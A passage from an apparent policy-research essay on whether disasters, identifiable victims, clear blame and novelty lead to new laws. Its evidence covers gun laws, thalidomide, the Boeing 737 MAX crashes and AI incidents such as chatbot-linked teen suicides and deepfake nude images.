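| Laws enacted | Up 32% | Up 7%, not statistically significant |
| Laws loosening gun control | Up 115% | Down, not statistically significant |
| Laws tightening gun control | No significant effect | No significant effect |

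The main effect of mass shootings on state gun law was therefore to loosen it where Republicans held the legislature. Many Republicans believe that armed citizens can stop a gunman, and after a shooting at Santa Fe High School in 2018, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons. Supporters of gun rights were also much better organised. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association.

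An event can thus strengthen the case for whatever those in power already wanted. In Kingdon's terms, the shooting drew attention to the problem, but each state's politics determined which proposal was linked to it. People who expect an accident to bring stricter regulation often overlook that it may well give the majority a reason to relax existing rules if the majority thinks those rules are part of the problem.

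The study does not rule out that shootings sometimes lead to stricter laws. Two people read a summary of each law without knowing which state or party it came from. The analysis of direction used only the 37 per cent of laws that both readers classed as tightening or both classed as loosening. The estimates for stricter laws are imprecise. States passed more of these laws after shootings with ten or more deaths, under both parties, but this result depends on only 11 cases. The method also removes anything that happens in every state at once, so it would not detect a national reaction. Christopher Poliquin, one of the researchers, told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects advocates of gun control to be better prepared with specific policies in future.

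Disasters have not reliably won over opponents in Congress either. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) examined 380 House votes between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, considered important for the environment. Fifteen came soon after one of five disasters: the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal in New York State, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Kahn compared each representative's votes on these 15 with their votes on other environmental issues in the same year.

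Representatives were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on votes linked to a disaster. Kahn thinks this is because the bills were more ambitious. The typical sponsor of a bill linked to a disaster had taken the environmental side in 73 per cent of votes over the years, compared with 57 per cent for sponsors of other bills. Once Kahn allowed for the sponsor's record, the 5.4-point difference almost disappeared. This evidence suggests that disasters encouraged committed environmentalists to propose more ambitious bills but did not make their colleagues more willing to support them.

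Nuclear liability is a good example because the House voted on similar proposals before and after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 1975 it voted 217 to 176 against removing the limit on what the industry would pay after an accident. In 1987, after both accidents, it voted 300 to 119 against a proposal for full compensation. Among representatives who voted both times, 25 switched from support to opposition and only five switched the other way. The public had reacted quite differently to Three Mile Island, with support for building more nuclear plants falling from 57 per cent a month before the accident to 46 per cent a month after it.

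Individual disasters differed widely from the average. Representatives were 15 points more likely than usual to take the environmental side after Love Canal and 27 points less likely after Chernobyl. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to move towards regulation, while representatives who got a larger share of their campaign money from companies tended to move away from it. Representatives were also more likely to miss a vote linked to a disaster, perhaps because they opposed the bill but didn't want voters to know.

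Kahn's data come from the League, which leaves out most votes on which nearly everyone agreed, including the House's 375 to 5 vote to pass its oil-spill bill. The data include only four closer votes on the details of that bill. They can therefore show how representatives voted on contested questions, but not how often a disaster leads to a law. All five disasters were also national news, so the sample leaves out accidents that nobody noticed.

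### Would technology accidents be different?

Earthquakes and storms may be a poor guide to how accidents with a new technology affect policy. Natural hazards recur, so governments already have agencies and routines for them, and officials may learn little from another flood. No company is to blame for an earthquake, though people may blame the builders of houses that collapsed. An accident with a new technology may be the first of its kind, and it usually involves a company whose conduct a law can restrict. Either difference could make reform more likely after a technology accident.

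Human error contributed to all five of Kahn's disasters, but the House reacted to them in very different ways, which suggests that having someone to blame is not enough to change policy. This evidence is thin, though. Chernobyl was a Soviet plant, and the American nuclear regulator could say that reactors in the United States had a different design. A mass shooting has an obvious culprit, but the culprit is one person, and the dispute over guns was already decades old. Neither case is much like the first serious accident in an industry with few rules of its own.

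To find out how often accidents change policy, researchers would need to start from accidents rather than laws. They would list every accident above a fixed level of harm in several technologies, along with near misses, whether or not journalists had covered them. They would record features such as victims, blame and novelty before looking up what governments did. They would then count the new laws, rules and budgets that followed each case within a fixed time, say two years, and compare that count with the one for similar places or periods without an accident.

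Anyone counting policy changes after disasters would also have to measure the size of each change, because a simple count would treat large and small changes as equal. By 2000 the Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $30 billion under the Superfund law that followed Love Canal. After Bhopal, Congress required factories to report their toxic emissions, and the office running that program had a budget of $6.6 million in 2004.

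The sample would need to be large. Suppose a law follows 10 per cent of accidents without some feature and 20 per cent of those with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 200 accidents of each kind. Few technologies have had that many serious accidents, so researchers would have to combine several industries, which makes the cases harder to compare.

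### What AI incident records can show

Many AI incidents have been recorded, but nobody has yet used them in this way. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, argues from the history of cars and aircraft that accidents drive the regulation of complex technologies. Lupo thinks they do so partly by revealing weaknesses that nobody could have identified beforehand, sometimes because the makers kept the workings secret. By 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads, which helped shift the aim of regulation from preventing collisions to building cars that protect people in a crash.

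The argument is plausible, but it comes from a literature review of technologies that governments ended up regulating, so it has the selection problem. Road deaths also built up over decades, which makes them an indicator in Kingdon's sense rather than a focusing event. Lupo then assesses what information three public databases of AI incidents hold, but does not count how many incidents led to rules.

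AI incident databases would be a doubtful basis for such a count. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that they depend mainly on news and trade media and have no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators. An incident therefore enters the record only if someone has already published something about it. Media attention is one of the steps between an incident and a law, so the databases can't show how many incidents never received it.

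The largest recent study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. The researchers gathered 9,705 entries from three such databases, each represented by one media article, and used a language model to classify the responses that the articles described. Their category for legal, regulatory and enforcement actions could include both a fine under an old law and a new rule, though only the new rule would be a policy change. The researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the responses, and a single article would often be too early to mention a law that passed a year later.

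*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) connects incidents to regulation more directly, but it studies compliance with existing rules rather than whether incidents change them. It looked at 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 for evidence that the organisations involved had followed existing rules and guidelines, for example by monitoring a system after its release. This is a rough measure of compliance, since the sample starts four years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Organisations had found only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues think that many problems which companies detect and fix internally never become public, so incident databases would miss them.

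Even with better records, researchers would still have trouble finding a control group. After a mass shooting in one state, they can use the other states, but a faulty AI model is usually on sale everywhere, so every legislature learns of the failure at once. Many legislatures are already writing AI laws, and some of those laws will follow an incident by coincidence. Researchers could compare the state where the victims lived with other states, or borrow Kahn's approach and compare bills about the fault that caused the incident with bills on other AI issues in the same legislature.

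## Do identifiable victims and vivid harm lead to new laws?

Dozens of American laws are named after people who died, often children. The identifiable victim effect, the tendency to respond more strongly to one named person than to a statistic, could explain this, but the experiments behind it have not held up well, and most of them measured donations rather than votes.

### The experiment with Rokia

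In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) describe the best-known test, which they ran at a university in Pennsylvania. They paid 121 people $5 each to fill in a survey about technology, then gave each person a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some people read that their money would go to Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her photograph. Others read figures on hunger in Africa, such as the 11 million Ethiopians who needed food.

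Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. A later experiment with 159 people dropped the lesson and added a third letter that included both Rokia and the figures.

| Letter | Average gift, no lesson | Average gift after the lesson | Average gift, later experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 | $2.38 |
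| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 | $1.14 |
| Rokia and statistics | – | – | $1.43 |

Without the lesson, people gave more than twice as much to Rokia as to victims described only by statistics. The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only because people gave less to Rokia. They also gave less to her when her story included the statistics or when they had to solve arithmetic problems first. Small and colleagues conclude that careful thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating any for large groups. If so, the effect is unlikely to survive in a legislature, where members hear statistics, cost estimates and objections for months before they vote.

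### How much of the effect is left?

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In an experiment like the one with Rokia, that would be a difference of roughly 20 cents, compared with the original $1.66. The effect was reliable mainly under narrow conditions, for example when the appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the problem.

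Even 0.05 may be too high, since studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. The largest study that later critics singled out from the collection had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, corrected for publication bias and got an average of 0.002. They also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment, with a plan registered in advance, and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication attempt and says it failed.

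In a related 2005 study, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people would give more to save one identified sick child than to save a group of eight. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans and found no such difference. Identifying a victim may affect people's emotions more reliably than their donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports experiments in which identified victims stirred people's feelings but did not reliably make them give more.

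The original experiment also changed several things at once. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that only Rokia's letter had a picture and a story, and only hers explained how the money would help. They wrote letters that matched on these points and tested them on 1,085 Americans. Whether the letter described one girl or many made no detectable difference to how much people said they would donate, or to their support for government aid. The experiment was too small to rule out a correlation of 0.05, but it would probably have detected one of 0.1.

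Some earlier policy research found the reverse of the identifiable victim effect. According to Hart and colleagues, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that Americans supported welfare more after seeing statistics on poverty than after a story about one poor person. This may be because people blame the individual for being poor. Few would blame a sick or murdered child, which may help explain why so many victims in named laws are young.

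### Why donations are a poor guide to votes

The failed replications don't settle whether victims matter in lawmaking, because donating part of $5 is a different kind of decision. A donor decides alone, within minutes, with nobody arguing for the other side, whereas a legislator decides on a rule that binds other people, after hearing from party leaders, lobbyists and voters. A legislator may also feel no special sympathy for a bereaved mother and still not want to be seen voting against her.

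*The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* (Petrova, 2026) describes three experiments that come closer to lawmaking. The psychologist Krystia Reed and her colleagues asked 112 students to vote on a real proposal to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention. Half also read about Rosemary, a teenager who had died by suicide after six weeks in solitary. Everyone who read her story supported the bill, compared with about three quarters of the others. In a second experiment, 194 adults read a bill on drug and alcohol monitoring for people on parole. Nearly 80 per cent of those who also read a victim's story supported it, compared with about 60 per cent of those who did not.

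The third experiment, with 365 students, tested the effects of the victim's name and story separately. The story raised support substantially, but the name alone made little difference. Calling a bill "Rosemary's Law" may therefore do little to raise support unless people also hear what happened to Rosemary.

These are large effects, but Reed's team compared a victim's story with no victim, so the experiments can't show that one victim is more persuasive than a thousand. The bills were also fairly popular to begin with. UTEP's *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), the university's announcement of the research, warns that sympathy often pushes aside rational evaluation of the policy. Sympathy was only part of what happened, because some students who read the plain text opposed the first bill after mistakenly concluding that it promoted solitary confinement, and nobody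 who read Rosemary's story made that mistake.

### From a family's loss to a bill

Families often alert legislators to problems the legislators had never heard of. Roll Call's *Putting a Face on a Bill* (2011) counted more than 30 bills in a single session of Congress that were named after people who had died. One was the Kelsey Smith Act, named after a murdered teenager whose phone company had refused to release her phone's location without a subpoena. Its sponsor, Representative Lynn Jenkins, said she would not have known about the problem without this case, and that a story is easier to remember than a bill number like "H.R. 847".

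The family then testifies, talks to journalists and meets undecided members. Opponents find it harder to argue that the bill is badly drafted, because doing so can seem to dismiss the death. The civil liberties lawyer Harvey Silverglate told Roll Call that this favours poorly considered laws, and has argued that a bill's title should describe only what the bill does.

Even so, naming a bill after a victim does not guarantee that it will win wide support, stay in force or be enforced. Phylicia's Law, a bill on safety plans for school trips, had seven co-sponsors when Roll Call wrote about it. Kristen's Act, which paid for a national database of missing adults, passed in 2000 but later lapsed when Congress failed to renew it. Tennessee legislators unanimously passed Amelia's Law, which requires some people on parole to wear monitoring devices. A year later, according to ScienceBlog, the departments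 responsible had not enforced it because they did not have the devices.

Some victims are also much more likely than others to have a law named after them. The criminologists Teresa Kulig and Francis Cullen examined 51 laws named after victims of violent crime between 1990 and 2016, 86 per cent of which honoured white victims, according to an Associated Press report on iNFOnews. Leibman studied all 43 such state laws from 1994 to 2005 and found that the typical victim was a white girl under 18. Both studies have the selection problem because they cover only laws that passed.

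A better test would also include places where no tragedy made the news. In *Scandals, Lawsuits, and Politics*, Gainsborough (2009) compared child-welfare policy across the American states over three years. A scandal meant at least three media stories about a child's injury or death that people blamed on the state's child-welfare agency, according to Bentley University. States with a scandal passed more child-welfare laws than other states but did not increase their spending. Gainsborough suggests that some of these laws were symbolic.

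That is some of the best evidence that a child's death can lead to legislation, and it shows how limited the legislation may be. It doesn't isolate the effect of a named victim, because every scandal also involved an agency that people could blame. Gainsborough notes in an earlier version of the paper that Ian Butler and Mark Drakeford found that policy quite rarely changed after British social-welfare scandals. In their view, a scandal can speed up a change already under way but cannot start one.

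### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is probably the clearest case of vivid harm contributing to a major technology law. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, especially missing or shortened limbs, in around 10,000 children worldwide.

The United States escaped most of this because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Its American distributor had still given pills to more than 1,000 doctors in a loosely supervised trial, and the FDA later counted 17 affected children in the country. Most of the photographs Americans saw were therefore of children in Europe.

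The harm from thalidomide was not enough on its own to produce the law. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, but most Americans took little notice until July 1962, when the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story about Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve it. The article presented her as a heroine and suggested that the same disaster could easily have happened in the United States. Less than three months later, on 10 October, President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after both chambers had passed their versions of the bill unanimously.

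The new law required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it, and to obtain the consent of patients in trials. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked but was dangerous. The FDA could already keep unsafe drugs off the market under a 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. The effectiveness requirement came from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had developed after hearings on the drug industry that began in 1959. The photographs helped him overcome opposition to a reform he already wanted, but the law did not include his proposals to reduce drug prices.

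### Chatbot deaths and California's SB 243

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and the case made national news. In January 2025 the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion" chatbots, with which users can have an ongoing relationship. Garcia testified in support of the bill.

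A second case came to light shortly before the final votes. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it at length with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The legislature passed SB 243 in September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, about 20 months after Setzer's death and just under a year after Garcia's lawsuit. The lawsuits helped keep attention on the problem for far longer than a week of news coverage would have.

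SB 243 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York acted before California, putting similar rules on AI companions into its budget in May 2025.

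California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. That month Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. A settlement compensates the families but is not a policy change. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, which went further than the law required.

### Fake nude images and the Take It Down Act

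In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and other girls into fake nude images and shared them on Snapchat. That same autumn, Francesca Mani, also 14, went public about a similar case at her school in New Jersey. Berry's family tried for nearly nine months to get the images taken down, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat.

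Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and both girls campaigned for it. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote before the session ended, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January. Melania Trump then backed the bill, and Berry attended the president's address to Congress in March 2025 as a guest. The House passed the bill 409 to 2 in April. President Trump signed it on 19 May, about 19 months after the images appeared.

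The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. According to RAINN's *Federal legislation*, it covers AI-generated deepfakes and requires platforms to remove images that people report. Victims of "revenge porn" had campaigned for years for a federal law on real images, so the teenagers' cases helped them too.

Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove a reported image. In January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to make sexual images of real women and children, the Senate unanimously passed another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of deepfakes sue. The Senate had also unanimously passed an earlier version in July 2024, but the House let it lapse despite that support and the sympathetic victims.

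### When the harm is spread across millions

AI incidents that do a little harm to many people seem to lead to less legislation. In January 2020 the *New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photographs from websites to build a face-recognition tool for police. Most of the people in the photographs didn't know. Regulators in several European countries fined the company under existing data-protection laws. In the United States, a bill aimed partly at Clearview, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House in April 2024 but never came to a vote in the Senate.

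Stolen records present the same difficulty, whether or not the thief used AI, as a hacker did against Mexican government agencies. In a larger and older case, the credit bureau Equifax announced in 2017 that hackers had taken data on more than 140 million Americans. Within nine months, Congress made it free to freeze a credit file, through a small provision in a law that mostly loosened banking rules. It did not pass a general data security law in response.

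These cases don't prove that having a named victim made the difference, because the average person in Clearview's database also suffered far less than Garcia or Berry did, and broad privacy rules affect many more companies than a ban on fake nude images.

### Do child-protection bills pass because they are easy?

Perhaps these bills passed because they cost companies little and the parties had little to disagree about. If so, bills with equally sympathetic victims should fail when they cost companies more or divide legislators.

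| Proposal | Young victims in the debate | Cost or opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Teenagers in fake nude images | Major platforms supported it | Law |
| SB 243, California, 2025 | Teenagers who died after using chatbots | Legislators removed some stricter rules | Law |
| AB 1064, California, 2025 | The same deaths | Strong industry opposition | Passed, then vetoed |
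| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Children whose parents blamed social media | Opposition from tech companies and civil liberties groups | Passed the Senate 91–3, no vote on the House floor |
| Background checks for gun buyers, 2013 | Twenty children killed at Sandy Hook school | Deep division over guns | 54–46 in the Senate, short of the 60 votes needed |

The two California chatbot bills are the closest comparison, because they reached Governor Newsom in the same year, after the same deaths. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, saying that AB 1064 might amount to a complete ban for minors. SB 243 had also become milder before it reached him, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support after the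 changes.

Every proposal in the table had young victims, so young victims can't explain why only some became law. Cost and political division fit the outcomes better. Gainsborough's finding is consistent with this, since passing a law is often cheaper than hiring more social workers. Congress has also protected children online without a prominent victim. In 1998 it passed a law on the collection of children's data, four months after regulators reported that most of the children's websites they had checked were collecting personal information.

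The table covers a handful of well-known cases rather than a proper sample, and it doesn't show that victims are irrelevant. The legislature passed AB 1064 despite the industry's opposition, and might not have done so without the deaths.

Expensive laws sometimes pass too. In 1990 Congress agreed to pay for the care of people with AIDS who could not afford it, in an act named after Ryan White, a teenager who caught HIV from contaminated blood. The act had 66 co-sponsors in the Senate, according to Roll Call. The drug amendments of 1962 are a stronger counterexample. They imposed heavy and lasting costs on a powerful industry, yet nobody in Congress voted against them after photographs of thalidomide's victims appeared.

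## How much do clear blame and novelty matter?

A law has to make somebody behave differently, so campaigners need to show who caused a harm as well as who suffered. If people blame the harm on bad luck, they may help the victims, but they have no reason to ask anyone to change. Novelty may matter too, because a new kind of accident can frighten people even when it hurts nobody.

### From bad luck to somebody's fault

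Deborah Stone described four kinds of causal story in a 1989 article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (reprinted 2022). The four kinds differ in whether someone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result.

| Causal story | Did somebody act on purpose? | Did anybody intend the result? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | No | No | A hurricane |
| Mechanical | No | Yes | An official who applies a rule exactly as written |
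| Inadvertent | Yes | No | A school-testing law that squeezes out art and music |
| Intentional | Yes | Yes | A company that sells cigarettes after learning they are harmful |

In the mechanical story, a machine, or a person behaving like one, carries out what somebody else designed or ordered. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in an open textbook on public administration, also uses this category for technical faults. In 2018 Hawaii sent residents a false missile warning. Human error caused the alert, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it.

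Stone argued that people do not treat a bad condition as a political problem until they believe somebody could control it. A causal story that blames somebody identifies who should stop, pay or be punished, and it strengthens the people who offer to fix the problem. Those who might be blamed therefore try to present the harm as an accident, or at least as an honest mistake. Stone also thought that explanations involving many institutions and a long history are weak in politics, even when true, because they don't single out anyone who could act.

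However, policy can move in a different direction from blame. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces American newspaper coverage of measles after a vaccine became available. Journalists first treated the disease as an accident of nature, then blamed parents who didn't understand vaccination and officials who had cut budgets, and finally blamed people who deliberately spread misinformation. As the coverage shifted towards blaming individuals, the federal government took on a larger role in providing vaccines and states made it easier to require them.

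Blame can also make people less willing to pay. *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation* describes two opposite effects from earlier research on environmental damage. People may be outraged that humans caused the damage and want to do more about it, or they may decide that the polluter should pay and offer less themselves. Clear blame should therefore increase support more for a rule that makes a company pay than for a programme that taxpayers fund.

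### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, so software called MCAS kept pushing it down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor and had not described it in the pilots' manual.

At first, blame was divided. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and its mechanics had fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash. The crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS controlled. Boeing stressed these points, while American pilots complained that nobody had told them about MCAS. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, which involved Boeing, the regulators, a repair shop, the airline and the crew.

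Where people placed the blame affected the remedy. *One Health in the public mind*, a study of how people explain diseases that spread from animals to humans, points out that how people define a problem shapes which solutions they regard as legitimate. If poor maintenance in Indonesia caused the crash, American law was barely relevant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure. In December 2018 the FAA itself estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

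On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on 11 March and European regulators did so on 12 March. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, when satellite data showed that the two aircraft had followed similar paths.

The second crash made explanations specific to Lion Air much less convincing. This airline had a better reputation, and its crew had cut power to the motor, as Boeing had advised, but still could not regain control. The crash also changed what people could say about Boeing and the FAA. Before October 2018 they might have made an honest mistake, an inadvertent cause in Stone's terms. By March 2019 they had known about the fault for more than four months and had let passengers keep flying.

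Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA has to approve the company employees who check designs on its behalf. This reversed the direction of policy, since a law signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash had encouraged the FAA to leave more of this work to manufacturers.

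Other things besides blame changed in March 2019. The death toll almost doubled, and the second crash killed eight Americans, whose families lobbied Congress. The grounding also kept the problem from fading from the agenda in the way Downs described, because airlines were losing money on parked aircraft and the FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020. One case can't separate these causes, but the difference between the FAA's responses to the two crashes is hard to explain without the change in blame.

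### Who answers for AI harms?

AI incidents with a known culprit do not seem to get the strongest response. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka found something close to the opposite. They examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and recorded whether the system's builder and user were known. Editors had tagged 48 of the incidents as having a response.

About 15 per cent of the incidents in which both the developer and the user were unknown drew a response, compared with about 4 per cent of those in which one known organisation had both built and used the system. The first group made up 9.4 per cent of all incidents but 29 per cent of those with a response, while the second made up almost 45 per cent of all incidents but only 33 per cent of those with a response. Four fifths of the incidents in the first group involved deepfakes.

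The figures don't mean that anonymous culprits are held to account more often. Editors created the tag for official statements by the companies involved, but only five of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. Most of the rest recorded what victims, parents, journalists or legislators did. The case of fake nude images at Francesca Mani's school in New Jersey accounts for 21 of the tagged reports. The comparison therefore rests on roughly 14 incidents with unknown culprits, several of which had young and sympathetic victims. Richards, Benn and Zilka suggest that people demanded new laws because the victims had no other recourse. There was nobody to sue and no clear offence to charge anyone with, so people blamed the gap in the law.

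Known companies often got away with doing very little after an incident. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post about learning from the experience. It opened an inquiry within a month when one of its products harmed another organisation. In cases where other businesses had deployed a large technology company's language model, the researchers found no response from the developer.

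Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a contrary conclusion in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They compared 75 incidents involving self-driving cars with 296 involving deepfakes, all from the same database. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests, several states investigated or tightened their rules, and reported incidents were back to their usual level within a year. A few companies ran all the self-driving fleets and needed permits to operate them, so regulators knew which companies to contact. But thousands of people had copied deepfake software, and nobody could recall it. After allowing for media attention and the spread of the software, Abraham and colleagues estimate that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of their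 data.

The statistics behind this contrast are weak. The researchers compared the six months before and after 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including crashes, new rules and company decisions. None had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The incident count moved in the expected direction after six events, moved the other way after eight and changed little after three. Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies reacted so fast that each six-month window contained both the shock and the recovery, but the results would look the same if the events had no effect.

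The database's monthly count also barely tracks what happens on the road, with a correlation of only 0.123 with the collisions that companies must report to California. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, the collisions it reported to the state fell almost to zero, while media reports of self-driving incidents rose. The evidence on deepfakes is slightly better, since reported incidents fell significantly after TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020. But this is one result among 22 events, and later international agreements and laws had no detectable effect.

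Separating company action from policy change makes the two studies easier to reconcile. A known company can pause, apologise or settle, which may satisfy people enough that they stop asking for a law. If no company can respond in these ways, people turn to the legislature. American self-driving policy fits this explanation reasonably well. Uber paused testing within days of Herzberg's death, but Congress did not respond with a national safety law. A bill that would mostly have made testing easier had passed the House in 2017 and died in the Senate in 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The test car's safety driver, who had been streaming a show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

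### Dread, the unknown and Three Mile Island

The psychologist Paul Slovic asked people how risky they thought various activities were. *Perception of risk* (1987) reports that most of their answers reflected two dimensions. The first, dread, is higher for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly or unfairly distributed. The second, the unknown, is higher for hazards that are new, that people can't observe, that science does not yet understand or that cause harm only later. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

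When several groups ranked the risk of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts mostly judged risk by how many deaths an activity or technology caused in a year. The groups were small, with 15 experts and 40 League members, but later surveys have found similar dimensions of risk perception in many countries.

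Slovic used the same two dimensions to explain signal value, which is how strongly people take an event as a sign of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may have little effect beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a reactor or a genetics laboratory, may alarm a whole country if people see it as the first of many.

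Three Mile Island was Slovic's main example. The meltdown began on 28 March 1979, when a valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that about two million people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Yet about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

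The commission stopped issuing new operating licences for almost a year. It then required better training for operators, changes to control rooms, and emergency plans for the area within ten miles of every plant. The industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. These real policy changes followed an accident with no known deaths, which counts against the idea that an incident needs vivid harm to change policy. But Baumgartner and Jones showed that the politics had turned against nuclear power some years earlier, so the accident doesn't tell us how much signal value alone can change policy. The regulator could also impose most of these rules without waiting for Congress.

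### Does a second incident help?

If an incident's signal value comes from novelty, a repeat should have less signal value. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and hardly any single crash changes the law. But regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash, which suggests that a repeat can strengthen the signal.

Bayes' rule helps to show when each is likely. Suppose people are judging whether a technology has a serious fault. After an accident,

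new odds of a fault = old odds × (chance of the accident if there is a fault ÷ chance if there is none)

As a hypothetical example, let an accident be ten times as likely with a fault as without one.

| What people think beforehand | Before any accident | After one accident | After two accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably sound | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| Probably dangerous | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

After one accident, people who trusted the technology think it is as likely as not to be faulty, and after two they are nearly certain it is. The second accident barely changes the view of people who already feared it. If accidents are just as likely without a fault as with one, as most people assume about ordinary car crashes, no number of them changes the odds that the technology is faulty.

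Before October 2018, most passengers assumed that a new Boeing was safe and that a plane crash had a local cause, so they learned a great deal from the second crash. Nuclear power was closer to the second row of the table by 1979, and one accident was enough. This reading is plausible, but the two cases also differ in other ways, including the number of deaths.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was also a repeat, although the public didn't know it. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power, the operators noticed in time, and nothing melted. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos warning that it could happen again, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

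Crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot show how repeated accidents can shift blame from the driver to the manufacturer. Journalists and investigators usually blame the driver in such cases. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one writer quoted by Richards, Benn and Zilka noted that this was the third parked emergency vehicle to be hit, and asked why the company was allowed to sell an unfinished system. Drivers make mistakes of all kinds, so three crashes into the same kind of object suggest a fault in the car. The US road-safety regulator did not open an investigation until August 2021, after 11 such crashes, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023.

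An accident can also make a hazard more frightening and less mysterious at the same time. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two small surveys taken just before and just after the Chernobyl disaster. Respondents in the second survey dreaded nuclear power more, but they also thought more was known about it and rated its severity lower. A series of accidents might therefore lose its value as a warning even while people remain afraid.

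### Agents that nobody is directing

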